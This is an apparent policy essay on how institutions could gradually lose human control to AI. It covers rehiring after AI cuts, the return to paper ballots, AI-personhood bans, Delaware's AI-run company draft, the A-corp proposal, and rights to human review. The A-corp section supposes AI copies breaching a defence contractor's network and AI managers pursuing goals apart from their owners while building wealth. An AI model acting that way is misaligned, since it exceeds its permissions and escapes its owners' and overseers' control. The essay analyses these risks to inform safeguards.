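A company that goes back to human workers also has to compete with companies that don't. Suppose human adjusters would cost the small insurer $400,000 a year more than AI, and the restoration cost adds $30,000 a year. With 10,000 policies, it would have to charge $43 more a year for each. Customers might accept that increase if every insurer made it, but many would leave a single insurer that did. Competition therefore discourages going back for much the same reason that it discourages boards from vetoing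 AI.

A national law could make all insurers go back together, but what exporters and armies would lose by going back also depends on what other countries do.

### Companies that rehired people

Some companies have already partly reversed their replacement of workers with AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. According to Finextra's *Klarna takes foot off AI gas*, Klarna's workforce had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 within a year because it did not replace people who left. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company thought it had gone too far and was recruiting again so that customers could always talk to a person.

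Klarna had kept much of its ability to fall back on human agents. It still outsourced work to a few thousand of them, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, so people who knew the job were answering its customers throughout. The return to human agents was also small. A company spokesperson told the journalist Joshua Hong (*AI rebounding*, 2026) that Klarna had begun directly hiring a "small number" of highly skilled people and needed human agents for complex and sensitive cases, which implies that AI still handled most of the rest.

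Ford had a similar experience in its factories. It hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality-control tools performed worse than expected, Bussewitz (2026) reports in *What to consider if a company … wants you back*. Ford could do this because such engineers still existed. Management experts told Bussewitz that companies often fail to document their procedures and overlook work that is not in anyone's job description. Undocumented knowledge is hard to recover once the people who have it are gone.

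It is hard to tell how common these reversals are. In a survey by SHL, a company that sells recruitment tests, 19.1% of American respondents said that an employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return. The same share of all American workers would be about 30 million people. But Hong also reports that employers cited AI in only 121,401 of the job cuts they announced in the first ten months of 2026. Announcements miss many cuts, but hardly enough to explain such a large difference.

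Surveys of employers are more plausible but come from firms with an interest in the subject. The staffing company Robert Half found that 32% of American hiring managers whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI later reinstated the same or similar roles. HCAMag's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports a February 2026 survey of 600 human-resources professionals by Careerminds, which helps laid-off workers find jobs. Of the organisations that had made such cuts, 35.6% had already rehired for more than half of the roles. The HR Digest's *A rehiring crisis has hit some businesses* adds that nearly a third of respondents said rehiring had cost more than the cuts had saved.

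Company records point to less rehiring. Axios's *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) describes data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies, in which about 5.3% of laid-off employees return to the same employer. The data cover layoffs for any reason, and they count people rather than roles, so they don't show when a company fills an old post with someone new.

Going back was relatively cheap for these companies because they did it soon. Over half of the respondents in the Careerminds survey needed to rehire within six months, when many former employees were still looking for work and other employers were still training people for the same jobs. If a whole industry stayed automated for ten years, a company that changed its mind would find few experienced people to hire, and those people could ask for generous terms. In the SHL survey, 51% of the workers whom employers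 had asked back wanted a substantial pay rise first, and 42% wanted written guarantees of job security.

Klarna and Ford also returned work to people because AI was doing it badly, so people had the advantage that Dixit's condition requires. That advantage will shrink wherever AI improves. Their decisions are therefore weak evidence that a company would take work back from AI that did it well, just to regain human control.

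### Two countries that returned to paper ballots

The Netherlands and Germany gave up voting machines that seemed to work. By 2006, nearly all Dutch municipalities used electronic voting. That October, a campaign group called "We do not trust voting computers" showed on television that someone with brief access to the most common machine could replace its chips and change the results. Another model gave off radio signals that could reveal how a person had voted. A government commission criticised how officials had approved the machines, and in 2008 the government decided to return to paper ballots and red pencils.

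In Germany, about two million people voted on similar machines in the 2005 federal election. A political scientist and his son, a physicist, challenged the use of the machines in the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled in March 2009 that it had been unconstitutional. The court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge. It let the result stand because there was no sign that the machines had malfunctioned or been tampered with, but Germany has voted on paper ever since.

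These cases show that people will sometimes give up a convenient technology so that they can still check what their institutions do. The German court objected to the machines because voters could not verify the count, whether or not it was right. The same reasoning could apply to an AI system that decided benefit claims accurately but in a way that no claimant could follow.

But voting was unusually easy to take back from machines. Almost anyone can learn in an evening to count ballots, and most German voters had never stopped using paper. Elections are years apart, which left time to print ballots and recruit helpers. The Netherlands had no competitors that could win over its voters by counting faster, and few other systems needed the result within seconds. A tax office that had relied on AI for twenty years would have only one of these advantages, the lack of competitors.

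### How the two paths compare

When AI replaces an institution, the old one survives intact for a while and then closes. An institution that is modified incrementally stays open but may gradually lose its ability to work without AI.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| **Replacement** | Customers can return to a human-run insurer at their next renewal | Someone has to found a new insurer and find capital, a licence and staff |
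| **Modification** | Managers can give work back to staff who still know it | The board can lawfully order a return, but few people know how to carry it out |

Suppose a human-run insurer loses 15% of its remaining policyholders each year to an AI-only rival and can't cover its fixed costs with fewer than half its original number. It will close in the fifth year. Until then, any customer can go back to it by paying a higher premium, and its adjusters practise every day. Once it closes, going back becomes much harder. For a few years, a new company could still hire its former staff, but it would have to win back customers who had got used to lower prices.

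Going back gets harder more slowly in a modified insurer than after replacement, and no closing date draws attention to the change. Because the company still exists, its directors can order a return without applying for a new licence or persuading customers to move. But it may have nobody who can value a damaged roof or explain why the AI set a particular price. It could hire such people from other insurers only if some had kept them. Firms that stay human-run can therefore make modification easier to reverse elsewhere.

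Whether the legal form or the knowledge is more valuable depends on the institution. An insurance licence takes time and money to get, but investors can found another insurer, so experienced staff may be harder to replace than the company itself. A supreme court's authority comes from a constitution, so if the court loses its skills, nobody can simply set up another. If AI had drafted its judgments for thirty years, the judges could still lawfully start writing their own immediately. They would probably be slow and make mistakes, but they could learn from old cases, and other courts and the public would still have to obey their decisions.

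## Where each path could be interrupted

Taking work back from AI gets harder over time, so it is usually easiest to interrupt either path before AI takes over the work. Replacement requires a new organisation to register, own assets, get a licence and rent computing power, and a government can set conditions on each step. Incremental modification happens inside organisations that have already completed these steps, so governments have to influence how those organisations buy AI, who makes the decisions and how many people can still do the work.

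### Legal persons and AI-run companies

Companies are legal persons, which means they can own property, make contracts and go to court in their own name. AI systems are not legal persons. Idaho passed a law in 2022 to keep it that way, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The survey *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* also lists Tennessee and finds that legislators have introduced related bills in twelve states. Utah's law forbids courts and government bodies to recognise AI, land, plants or bodies of water as persons, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban*.

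Laws against AI personhood do little to prevent replacement, because an AI-only firm doesn't need its AI to be a legal person. The company is the legal person, people own it, and AI makes the decisions. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes an AI agent called Luna that has run a shop in San Francisco since April 2026, setting prices and hiring staff. Besides banning AI personhood, Missouri's bill would bar AI from corporate roles and from owning property.

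| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Idaho, North Dakota, Utah, Tennessee** | AI cannot be a legal person | Passed |
| **Oklahoma** | The same | The House voted for it 94 to 2 in March 2026 |
| **Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina, Washington** | Similar bans | Bills pending in June 2026 |
| **Wyoming, Tennessee** | Software can govern some registered organisations | Passed |
| **Delaware** | An AI agent could manage a company with one owner | Draft, not yet introduced in November 2026 |
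| **Argentina** | A company could have no human shareholders | Bill, still under debate in September 2026 |

Tennessee appears twice because it bars AI personhood but recognises decentralised autonomous organisations, which members govern through software rules. The Regulatory Review still listed Tennessee's ban as pending in June 2026. But in *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) counted at least four states with bans in November.

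The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create a type of company called an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, in a 30-month trial. An AI agent would manage each AIC. Its single owner would have to be a person or an ordinary Delaware company, keep a minimum amount of cash in the AIC, and be technically able to shut the agent down. One AIC could not own another, although placing an ordinary company between them might get around that rule. A state committee would approve each AIC and could exempt it from licensing requirements if the agency responsible for them agreed.

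Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that prohibition would fail and drive AI-run businesses offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Both have a stake in the plan. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the plan's work with industry, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, who would chair the committee. Their argument is stronger for trading or software than for home insurance, because an offshore insurer would still need a licence to sell policies to American homeowners.

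A supervised trial could also provide evidence about how AI-run firms behave. But Quinn points out that the draft would exempt many of the records from Delaware's freedom of information law, so the public might not see that evidence. In October 2026 the chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

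Argentina's bill is more permissive. It would let AI agents or robots run a company that signs contracts and holds assets, with or without human shareholders. But Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* that even the most autonomous form of company would need a human legal representative and a human founder with unlimited liability for its initial obligations. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the government decided in August, after weeks of objections, to change the part on automated companies. In September, experts interviewed for ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) still called the bill a leap into the void.

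The Regulatory Review and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* both consider the American bans premature, and the survey advises lawmakers to avoid lasting commitments on personhood. But a legislature can repeal a ban by an ordinary vote, while personhood could be hard to withdraw once AI systems had it. This is a good reason to be slower to grant personhood than to refuse it, but not a reason to declare that AI cannot be conscious, since that declaration doesn't affect who runs companies.

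### The A-corp

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose that AI should run companies, but only companies of a special kind. They start from the problem that it is hard to know which AI did something. In their example, someone asks an AI system to speed up a home internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other developers' models, and one of the AIs gets into a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the AIs no longer exist and nobody can tell which one was responsible.

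They propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which is owned by identifiable people and run by AI. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. An act on its behalf has legal effect only if it carries a secure digital certificate. The AI manager can give other AIs limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100. Anything done with the certificate counts as the company's act, so a court doesn't have to work out which copy of the AI did what.

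The certificate leads investigators to a human owner. Arbel and colleagues also want the A-corp to restrain AI directly, because owners can't watch everything their agents do. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, and an A-corp that causes harm would lose both in damages. Its managers would therefore have reason to obey the law and to share control only with AIs with the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their assets and go bankrupt.

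This process would favour A-corps with consistent goals, but those goals might differ from their owners'. Owners could respond by taking out the money and closing the company. But Arbel and colleagues concede that the owner of a profitable A-corp might prefer to let the AI use some of the assets for its own purposes, as a kind of salary. AI agents could then build up their own wealth, as Beren Millidge predicts, without anyone breaking a rule.

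Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment by helping AI accumulate resources. They reply that AI will do a growing share of the work in any case, and that without A-corps the profits may go to the few companies that own the technology. A government could tax A-corps and share out the money. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record.

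The reply is convincing about registration, because an A-corp register would show regulators which firms are AI-only. It is less convincing about votes and taxes, because it assumes that people still control the government. If ministers approve whatever their AI advisers draft, a law limiting the size of A-corps might never reach parliament. So A-corps would be safe only as long as incremental modification had not gone far in government.

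Hoel and Aguirre oppose such companies altogether. They argue that almost any right granted to AI, including the right to run a company without people, leads step by step to human disempowerment. They want natural persons to control AI systems, but they too want those systems registered and their decisions readable by a court. The two sides agree that someone must be able to trace what AI does, but disagree about whether a human owner is enough or a human must also be in charge.

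### Liability, licences and computing power

Limited liability means a company's owners can lose only what they put into it. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI would make this protection easy to abuse. AI-run companies cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business among many companies with very little money in each.

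Suppose a delivery firm has 100 self-driving vans, $1 million in capital and no insurance. If one van causes $500,000 of damage, the firm can pay in full. If the owner instead puts each van into its own company with $10,000 in capital, the total capital is the same but the victim gets only 2% of the damages. Zucca adds that many such companies would use the same model, so one defect could cause accidents in all of them at once. Insurers need risks to average out, and these would not. The model's developer is best placed to prevent the defect but bears only a small part of the cost under current rules.

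Regulators could deal with the first problem by setting capital requirements for everything an owner controls, and with the second by making developers pay more of the damages. Either change would make AI-only firms bear costs they could otherwise leave to their victims, but neither would stop a firm that operated carefully and at low cost.

Licences are more direct, because an insurer can't lawfully sell a policy without one. A regulator can refuse to license an AI-only insurer, or require it to employ people who handle appeals. But many trades need no licence, and a regulator whose job is to protect policyholders may have no legal ground for refusing a firm that pays claims promptly.

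Every AI-run firm also needs computing power. Arbel and colleagues propose requiring businesses to check an AI agent's credentials before dealing with it, much as banks check their customers' identities. If data centres had to do the same, an unregistered firm would have trouble running at all. A cap on computing power would be less selective. Processing home insurance claims takes so little that any cap low enough to stop an AI-only insurer would also stop many ordinary businesses. A cap could work better against a robot economy like the one in *AI 2027*, which needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide.

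### Buying AI for courts and ministries

Governments can influence modification most directly through procurement, because they are the customer. A tax office can refuse to buy a system unless the supplier provides full logs, gives notice of each update and lets inspectors plant false cases to see whether staff catch them. Without notice, officials who check few decisions may not realize for years that an update has changed the AI's choices.

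The contract can also make it easier to leave an AI supplier. In April 2025 the White House budget office told American agencies to protect themselves against dependence on one AI supplier, for instance by ensuring they could move their data and models elsewhere. This helps an agency switch suppliers, but for people to take over the work, the agency would also need records that its staff could read and a written account of how it decides cases.

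These terms have to be in the first contract, while the office can still do its own work and can turn down a supplier that refuses them. Once it has lost its experienced staff, it has to accept more or less what the supplier offers.

### Rights to a human decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to refuse a decision made entirely by a computer if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

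An office might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign what the computer produces. Guidance that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 rules this out, because it requires the official to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to an AI system that only "recommends" decisions, if officials rely heavily on its recommendations.

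The EU's AI Act regulates the design of AI systems as well as individual decisions. Under Article 14, developers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it, stop the system, and stay aware of their tendency to trust a machine too much. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

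An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, welfare benefits and courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The delay is long compared with the time human review took to decline at the software company whose developers doubled their output.

Both laws mainly protect individuals from particular decisions. Article 22 would help a homeowner whose insurance claim a computer had rejected, and Article 14 would cover an AI system that assessed someone for welfare benefits. Neither was written for AI that prepares an insurer's strategy or a ministry's budget, although control over an institution depends more on its strategy and budget than on individual cases. Customers could still have a right to a human decision on every claim after people had stopped deciding how the insurer worked.

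### More than a signature

Human review can affect decisions only if reviewers have enough time. Suppose ten officials in a benefits office each spend 35 hours a week reviewing an AI's decisions. With 1,000 cases a week, they have 21 minutes for each. If the AI lets the office take on 10,000 cases a week, they have about two minutes for each, and officials who must approve every decision will do little more than sign. The office might do better to choose 1,000 cases at random and review those properly, as long as people whose cases weren't chosen could still ask for a review.

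Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the AI they are checking. An official who reads only the AI's summary of a file can catch a bad argument but not a missing document. Reviewers have to know the work well enough to recognise a plausible mistake. And disagreeing with the AI must not hurt their careers, as it will if managers judge them by the number of cases they close.

Even a reviewer with all of these may have no real choice. If rejecting the AI's budget would leave a ministry with no budget, the minister will sign. Real authority requires an alternative, such as a second proposal from an independent team or permission to continue with last year's budget.

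An institution can test much of this by planting mistakes for reviewers to catch. Article 14 gives people the means to override AI, but it doesn't set a minimum share of mistakes they must catch. A regulator could add one, which would be harder to meet by signing off without checking than a rule about how many decisions people must review.

### Required fallback capacity

A rule on fallback capacity would require an institution to keep enough people, skills and equipment to do essential work without AI. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has imposed a similar rule in finance since January 2025, requiring banks and insurers to have plans for leaving the technology suppliers that support their critical functions. But an insurer can comply by planning to switch to another AI supplier, so the Act does more to protect the insurer from a supplier's failure than to preserve human control.

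A stronger rule would require the institution to switch its AI off for a few days each year, on dates an inspector chose. Staff would not have to do all of the AI's work during that time. The benefits office in the earlier example needed 25 officials to decide 1,000 cases a week. If only 300 of those cases were urgent, eight officials could decide them and let the rest wait, though the growing backlog would limit how long the office could work this way. Those officials would need regular practice, so they might decide some real cases themselves throughout the year.

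Staff who work without AI seem unnecessary when nothing goes wrong. A firm that cuts them gains an advantage over rivals that keep them, and a ministry that cuts them saves money before the next election. An institution is therefore unlikely to keep these staff as a fallback unless a law requires it and outsiders test whether the fallback works. Keeping them also costs more if AI lets the institution take on far more work than people ever did.

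### How a measure against one path can feed the other

A rule that slows modification raises incumbents' costs, which helps any entrant that escapes the rule. Keeping entrants out protects incumbents, and they can go on automating from within.

Suppose the home insurer has half a million policies, an AI-only entrant has 50,000, and each human adjuster costs $70,000 a year. If a government wants insurers to keep some adjusters as fallback capacity, the effect depends on how it writes the rule.

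| Rule | Yearly cost per policy for the incumbent | Yearly cost per policy for the entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Only established insurers must keep adjusters, 200 in this case | $28 | $0 |
| Every insurer must keep at least 50 | $7 | $70 |
| Every insurer must keep one for every 2,500 policies | $28 | $28 |

The first rule lets the entrant undercut the incumbent by $28 a year on every policy. It is meant to keep people in the industry, but it could drive the company that employs them out of business. The second rule makes entry very expensive and lets the incumbent dismiss all but 50 of its adjusters. The third treats the two companies alike, though a foreign insurer outside the government's reach could still undercut them.

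Delaware's draft could create the first situation, because it allows exemptions for AI-run companies that ordinary competitors would not get. Consumer protection law would still apply to the AI-run companies, and an agency that saw the danger could refuse the exemption. The GDPR comes closer to the third situation, since it applies both to European companies and to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU.

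Barriers to entry can block replacement but not incremental modification. A ban on AI-only insurers would leave the old insurer free to automate until only its board was human. AT&T automated its telephone exchanges after 1913 with almost no threat from new competitors. Even if a rule required a human to run every company, humans could still lose control incrementally if the director signed whatever the AI prepared. Rules against replacement therefore depend on the same conditions as human review to keep humans in control.

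A government could reduce the conflict by regulating the activity, for example by requiring anyone who decides insurance claims to meet the same standard. This is easiest in licensed industries that serve local customers and hardest in international trade, where a government can impose costs on its own firms but not on foreign ones.

### Whether red tape can last

Raymond Douglas, Kulveit's coauthor and the writer of the post on research projects, calls red tape against gradual disempowerment "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". Its short-term value depends on finding useful, feasible barriers that officials can observe and enforce.

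The long-term pessimism fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument that automating firms will have more and more money for lobbying. Each rule that keeps people involved also costs more in lost output as AI improves. A review requirement that costs a firm 1% of its revenue may survive for decades, but one that costs half will have powerful opponents.

Some costly rules do survive for a long time, though. Rich countries have banned child labour for generations, even though some employers would profit from it. The bans have lasted because voters think child labour is wrong and most competitors face the same ban. Rules on human control might last too if people came to value them for their own sake, as the German court valued an election count that citizens could check. But banning child labour also produced better-educated workers, while keeping people in jobs that AI does better may bring no such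 economic gain.

Temporary rules can still be useful. A five-year delay gives courts time to work out what counts as meaningful review and gives regulators time to collect the warning signs they lack. The delay achieves much less if offices let their experienced staff retire in the meantime.

### AI that works with people

Douglas would also like developers to build AI that complements people instead of replacing them. They could design benchmarks that score a person and an AI working together, and build better tools for such work in more fields, as the code editor Cursor has done for programming. But it is harder to train a model to ask a question at the right moment than to train it to make a user believe it has done the job, and tests with human users are expensive.

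A commenter on the post asked why this would help if full automation soon followed anyway. The commenter also doubted that it would delay automation much, because improving AI's general abilities is the best way to make it more helpful to people and also makes it better at working alone. Douglas accepts that full automation will probably come eventually by default, but he thinks the period in which people with AI outperform AI alone is worth extending because it is especially valuable for solving problems. He also hopes better tools for joint work would draw some investment away from fully autonomous agents, though he admits they might do the opposite.

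The history of the tractor supports the commenter's point about timing, since farmers gave up their horses once tractors could do all the work. But unlike the horses, people could use the extra years to write laws and build institutions. The case for complementary AI depends on whether they use that time well.

By the logic of Imas and colleagues' model, encouraging complementary AI would make sudden replacement less likely, but it would make it easier for companies to pass through every stage of modification.

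### A representative for every citizen

Another proposal is to give every person an AI system that represents their interests. It could read their contracts and official letters, negotiate on their behalf and contest decisions. This could make a right like the one in Article 22 more useful, since few people now have the time or knowledge to challenge an automated decision.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such representatives, but *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that they would not be enough. Companies and states would have representatives too, and could pay for stronger ones. Today, a large company can hire better lawyers than someone who sues it, but those lawyers are human, so one clever person can sometimes outwit them. Someone with a cheap AI model would have much less chance against a company that spent heavily on computing power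 for the best one.

Companies would keep their advantage even if they were given more representatives of the same strength instead of stronger ones. A company's AI systems can share information and pursue one strategy, while the systems representing a million citizens pursue different goals. A commenter replied that representatives of people with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do. This is plausible for a group with a single clear aim, such as tenants of the same landlord, but less so for a whole electorate, whose members disagree about what they want as well as how to get it.

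The post concludes that people would also need something like a state committed to strengthening its citizens' influence. Another commenter proposes that the government run the system itself and assign each citizen an equally powerful AI representative. Each person could adjust their representative's values, and the representatives would debate under fixed rules in a parliament as large as the population. The government would have to ban or restrict private AI representatives, because otherwise wealthy people would buy better ones.

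That would remove the inequality between citizens, but it would give whoever ran the system great power over all of them. A small change to every representative could shift the outcome of a vote without any citizen noticing. Independent inspectors could look for such changes by asking copies of the representatives questions that their owners had already answered. Citizens would still need to follow politics well enough to know what they wanted their representatives to say.
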